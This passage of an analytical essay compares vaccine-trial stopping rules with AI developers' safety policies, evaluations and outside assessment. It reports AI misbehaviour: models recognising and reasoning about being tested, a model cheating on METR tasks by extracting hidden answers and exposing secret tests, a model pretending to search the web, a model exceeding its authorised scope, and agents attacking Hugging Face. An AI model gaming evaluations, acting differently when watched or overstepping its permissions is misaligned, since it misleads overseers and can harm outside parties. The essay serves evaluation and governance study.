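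Endpoints that occurred more often gave more information but measured the danger less directly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and people with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A model of all the tasks, which the researchers devised after seeing the data, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Symptomatic COVID-19 was probably a better guide to severe disease than success at cell culture is to success at the whole workflow, because someone who can grow cells may still be a long way from making a virus.

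The researchers changed their plan in two ways before learning who was in which group. They replaced the statistical test with one that suits small counts, and they lowered the success threshold for one task fivefold because participants had received too little material to reach the original. As with Pfizer's dropped look, the researchers were blinded, so they could not have chosen either change to favour a particular result.

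### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a virus, a language model may behave differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. For each kind of traditional test, the copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

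A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it. But in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the tests of dangerous or dishonest behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This reasoning seemed to affect its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

Early looks don't protect against this problem, because more prompts only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it recognises a test, its answers are correlated to an extreme degree. Kaur argues that all the results then depend on that single choice, and more prompts can't reveal anything beyond it.

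A comparison of two training methods can mislead if one method makes the model better at recognising tests. The new copy could then fail less often in testing but just as often with real users. It would pass the early look at 32 failures. The false-positive rate would still be 2%, but only for the claim that the new copy fails less often in tests. Blinding the graders would not help, because the bias is in the answers they grade.

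Realistic prompts reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in ordinary use. Some types of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Where the two methods could be compared on these, continuing real conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

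But the method made one large error. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, when the true figure was 35.2. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

### Disputes over what counts as success

Vaccine trials had disputes about endpoints, such as Doshi's objection to the definition of severe disease, but a laboratory could confirm each infection. In a capability test, the score may depend on a judgment about whether the model solved the task or cheated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

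METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

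| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule affected the result more than chance did under METR's standard method. No boundary for early looks can correct for that. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, so it was not a neutral compromise.

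A rule fixed in advance prevents a developer from picking the most convenient number. METR already had such a rule, but it still did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the model's skill at finding flaws in the test.

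When an experiment compares two training methods, graders who don't know which copy of the model produced an answer can apply a written definition of failure, as blinded assessors do in clinical trials. When a test covers a single model, the tester can state beforehand which scoring rule is primary, and publish the results under the alternatives too. The tester can also commit to calling the result inconclusive if different rules put it on opposite sides of the threshold. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

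## Can AI developers commit to staged decisions as vaccine makers did?

AI developers have adopted parts of the vaccine makers' approach, including published safety policies, reviews between stages and outside assessors. But as of early December 2026 they still write their own criteria, see the results first and decide for themselves whether to continue. Vaccine makers had less freedom, for four reasons:

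- They published protocols with numerical success boundaries, and Pfizer and BioNTech needed the FDA's approval to drop even one interim analysis.
- The FDA set the minimum efficacy.
- An outside committee saw the results by group before the company's executives did.
- No company could sell a vaccine without authorisation.

The other three had force because vaccine makers needed authorisation. The FDA's guidance was not legally binding, but a company that ignored it risked having a vaccine it could not sell.

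| Arrangement | Criterion fixed beforehand? | Timing fixed beforehand? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech trial | Yes | Yes, by case counts, changed once with FDA approval | The FDA |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Partly, as capability levels with required safeguards | In outline | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy since then | Less so, because a pause now depends on its lead over competitors | Periodic risk reports | Anthropic, with some outside review |
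| OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 | No | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Initial guidelines only | Before a major training run continues | OpenAI |
| Outside assessors inside OpenAI | The questions, but no pass mark | Yes, for the pilots | OpenAI, after the assessors report |
| White House accord | No | No | The company, with an external auditor |

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

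Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each would require. Under that policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. An earlier overview, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compared three developers' policies and found that all of them included conditions for halting.

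Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and external review.

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They accept that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and blame Anthropic for that impression. They also argue that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that the old text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that if the promise had depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that.

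The commenter has the stronger argument about the wording, but clear wording was not enough, because Anthropic could change the policy without anyone's permission. Pfizer and BioNTech did not have that freedom. By 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4. Some revisions added checks. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

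A disagreement in November showed why it matters who applies a criterion. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR and that the company would publish its own analysis of its standing under the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

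A data monitoring committee could have settled such a question by counting cases. METR could only place a rate of progress between 1.3 and 3, which leaves far more room for argument. A plan that uses such a rate therefore has to specify the measure, the method and the treatment of uncertainty in advance.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

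OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, and they show that a company can stop without a regulator. But OpenAI made them in response to incidents and test results. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which is a matter of judgment rather than a preset boundary.

Even a well-planned trial may need an unplanned pause, because no protocol can list every possible harm. Janssen's vaccine trial, for example, paused when one participant developed a blood clot. Advance commitment matters more for the decision to resume than for the decision to pause, because by then the developer has a strong interest in continuing.

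On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed a rule for that decision. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

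Some of OpenAI's guidelines resemble stopping rules. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block progress. A live monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. The automatic pause most closely resembles a vaccine trial's stopping boundary, because nobody has to decide to stop while under pressure to continue.

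The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### What the outside assessors can see

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide what that auditor will test.

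OpenAI presented its next step as support for its commitments under the accord. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it said that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can examine several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can't publish results on internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

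Apollo Research has six people and four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control. Apollo describes its right to explain the limits of its work as essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

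Critics compare this with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scope is narrow, conversations with employees are restricted and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

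More access would help, but assessors would still not be equivalent to a data monitoring committee, because AI developers run most of their own tests and can watch the scores every day. Executives in vaccine trials were not shown the results. An outside body could provide some of this protection by writing its own prompts, keeping them secret and telling the developer only whether the model passed or failed, on an agreed date.

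Secrecy can also work against the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. Because that is a serious reason not to publish the details, there is a strong case for giving a second reader, such as a regulator, full access.

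Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also allow the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly grant such a delay. But a fix changes the model, so the assessor has to repeat the tests that matter for the release decision.

### Who can block a release?

In the United States, none of these arrangements requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. An executive order of June 2026 asks for one month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The laboratory trial of AI help described earlier took eight weeks, so even a willing developer could fit such a study into the month only by starting with an earlier version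 of the model.

Other laws give the authorities information or a remedy after the event. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can deter carelessness, but it can't keep a company from releasing a model before it has been properly tested.

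### The reversed burden of proof

Weak data keep a vaccine from being approved, so vaccine developers have a reason to test thoroughly. But weak data can make an AI model look safe, as in the laboratory trial of AI help. In many safety evaluations, a model passes if testers find no harmful behaviour, so a smaller or weaker test is easier to pass.

The rule of three shows how little a clean result can prove. If a model fails on each independent prompt with probability p, its chance of getting through n prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

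(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 prompts and no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

A developer can restore the burden of proof used in vaccine trials by making "the failure rate is at least 0.1%" the null hypothesis and releasing the model only if the data reject it. The plan has to fix the number of prompts and the number of failures allowed. The table shows three such plans, each with 95% confidence, and how often each would pass a model whose true failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the limit.

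| Failures tolerated | Prompts needed | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

Requiring a perfect score therefore rejects about a quarter of good models, and a developer whose model fails will be tempted to run the test again. A somewhat larger test that allows one or two failures is fairer and just as strict. All three plans assume that the prompts resemble real use and that the model does not detect that it is being tested.

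By the same rule, a side effect that appeared in none of the 18,900 or so vaccinated people in Pfizer's main safety group could still have affected one in 6,300 people, so regulators kept watching for harm after authorisation. AI developers can do the same for failures they can detect and survive.

Counting failures can't show that a model is safe enough when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million prompts without a failure, and a million conversations could still contain one disaster. A developer then needs a different kind of argument, for example that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or that its containment would hold. Safety cases are attractive mainly because they can include such arguments. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think a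 system is safe enough to develop or deploy. One objection is that a developer will write a persuasive case for its own product. Pharmaceutical companies do this too, and the safeguard there is a regulator who can reject the case.

### Proposals for staged approval

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, modeled his proposal on aircraft certification. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Of the proposals here, this is the most like vaccine regulation.

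One objection to requiring approval before release is that government moves too slowly. Amodei opens the essay by comparing political institutions to a tree that takes a day to say hello. An agency could partly answer this by reviewing data as they arrive, as the FDA did in 2020. A harder objection is that approval before release comes too late for some harms. For example, a release rule would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during an internal test.

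OpenAI's own process has earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages:

- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments, with no live internet access during frontier training.
- In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and OpenAI monitors every use that involves tools.
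- In external deployment, the model becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. The stages resemble clinical phases, since exposure grows as evidence accumulates, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model advances. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review that decision, and a committee of the foundation's board may oversee it.

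On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. Before a developer crossed one, it would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To measure capability they suggested perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

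perplexity = e^(−average of ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Such a trigger would work rather like a case count. It depends on how capable the model has become, not on how safe it looks, so a developer could not choose a flattering moment for the review. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An independent body could deal with the comparison and verification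 problems by running every company's models on the same hidden texts, but gains from reasoning would need a separate test.

The larger gap is enforcement, which OpenAI leaves open. OpenAI argues that common standards would let cautious companies slow down without losing ground, and the history of Anthropic's pledge supports this. But that history also suggests that companies will revise a voluntary standard once a rival ignores it. A workable plan would combine OpenAI's checkpoints during development, a capability measure that sets their dates, and an agency like the one Amodei proposes, which can refuse approval.

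### Which stages could overlap?

Vaccine developers could overlap phases because an early problem would harm only a limited number of volunteers who had accepted the risk. An AI agent that escapes a test can harm people who never agreed to take part. An AI developer can therefore overlap two stages only if it can contain and undo any harm.

Testing can overlap with training as long as the model stays isolated. Evaluators can examine intermediate versions while training continues, and outside reviewers can read the documents as staff finish them. Evaluators still have to repeat the decisive tests on the finished model with new prompts. If a developer picks the version that scored best, part of that version's lead is luck, as with the best-looking dose in a merged trial.

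Developers can also buy computing capacity for a launch before the results arrive, as vaccine makers produced doses before their trials finished. This puts only money at risk, but once developers have spent it, they are under pressure to release. Vaccine makers faced the same pressure in 2020, but they could not approve their own vaccines.

A full stop makes sense before a model first gets tools or internet access outside isolation, and after any serious alert during training. It also makes sense before a model helps train or oversee its successors, because a flaw could carry over into the next model before anyone noticed it.

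Public release can proceed in growing steps, with the rule of three helping to set their size. After n conversations without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, so a next step with k times as many conversations could produce about 3k failures. That is about three failures for a step as large as all the previous ones combined, and about thirty for a step ten times that size. Growing from 3,000 conversations to three million takes about ten of the smaller steps or three of the larger ones. If each step lasted a week, the smaller steps would take seven weeks longer.

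Staged decisions work only while the developer can still withdraw the model. Publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, lets anyone copy and run it, so the developer needs to stop and have all the evidence before publishing them.
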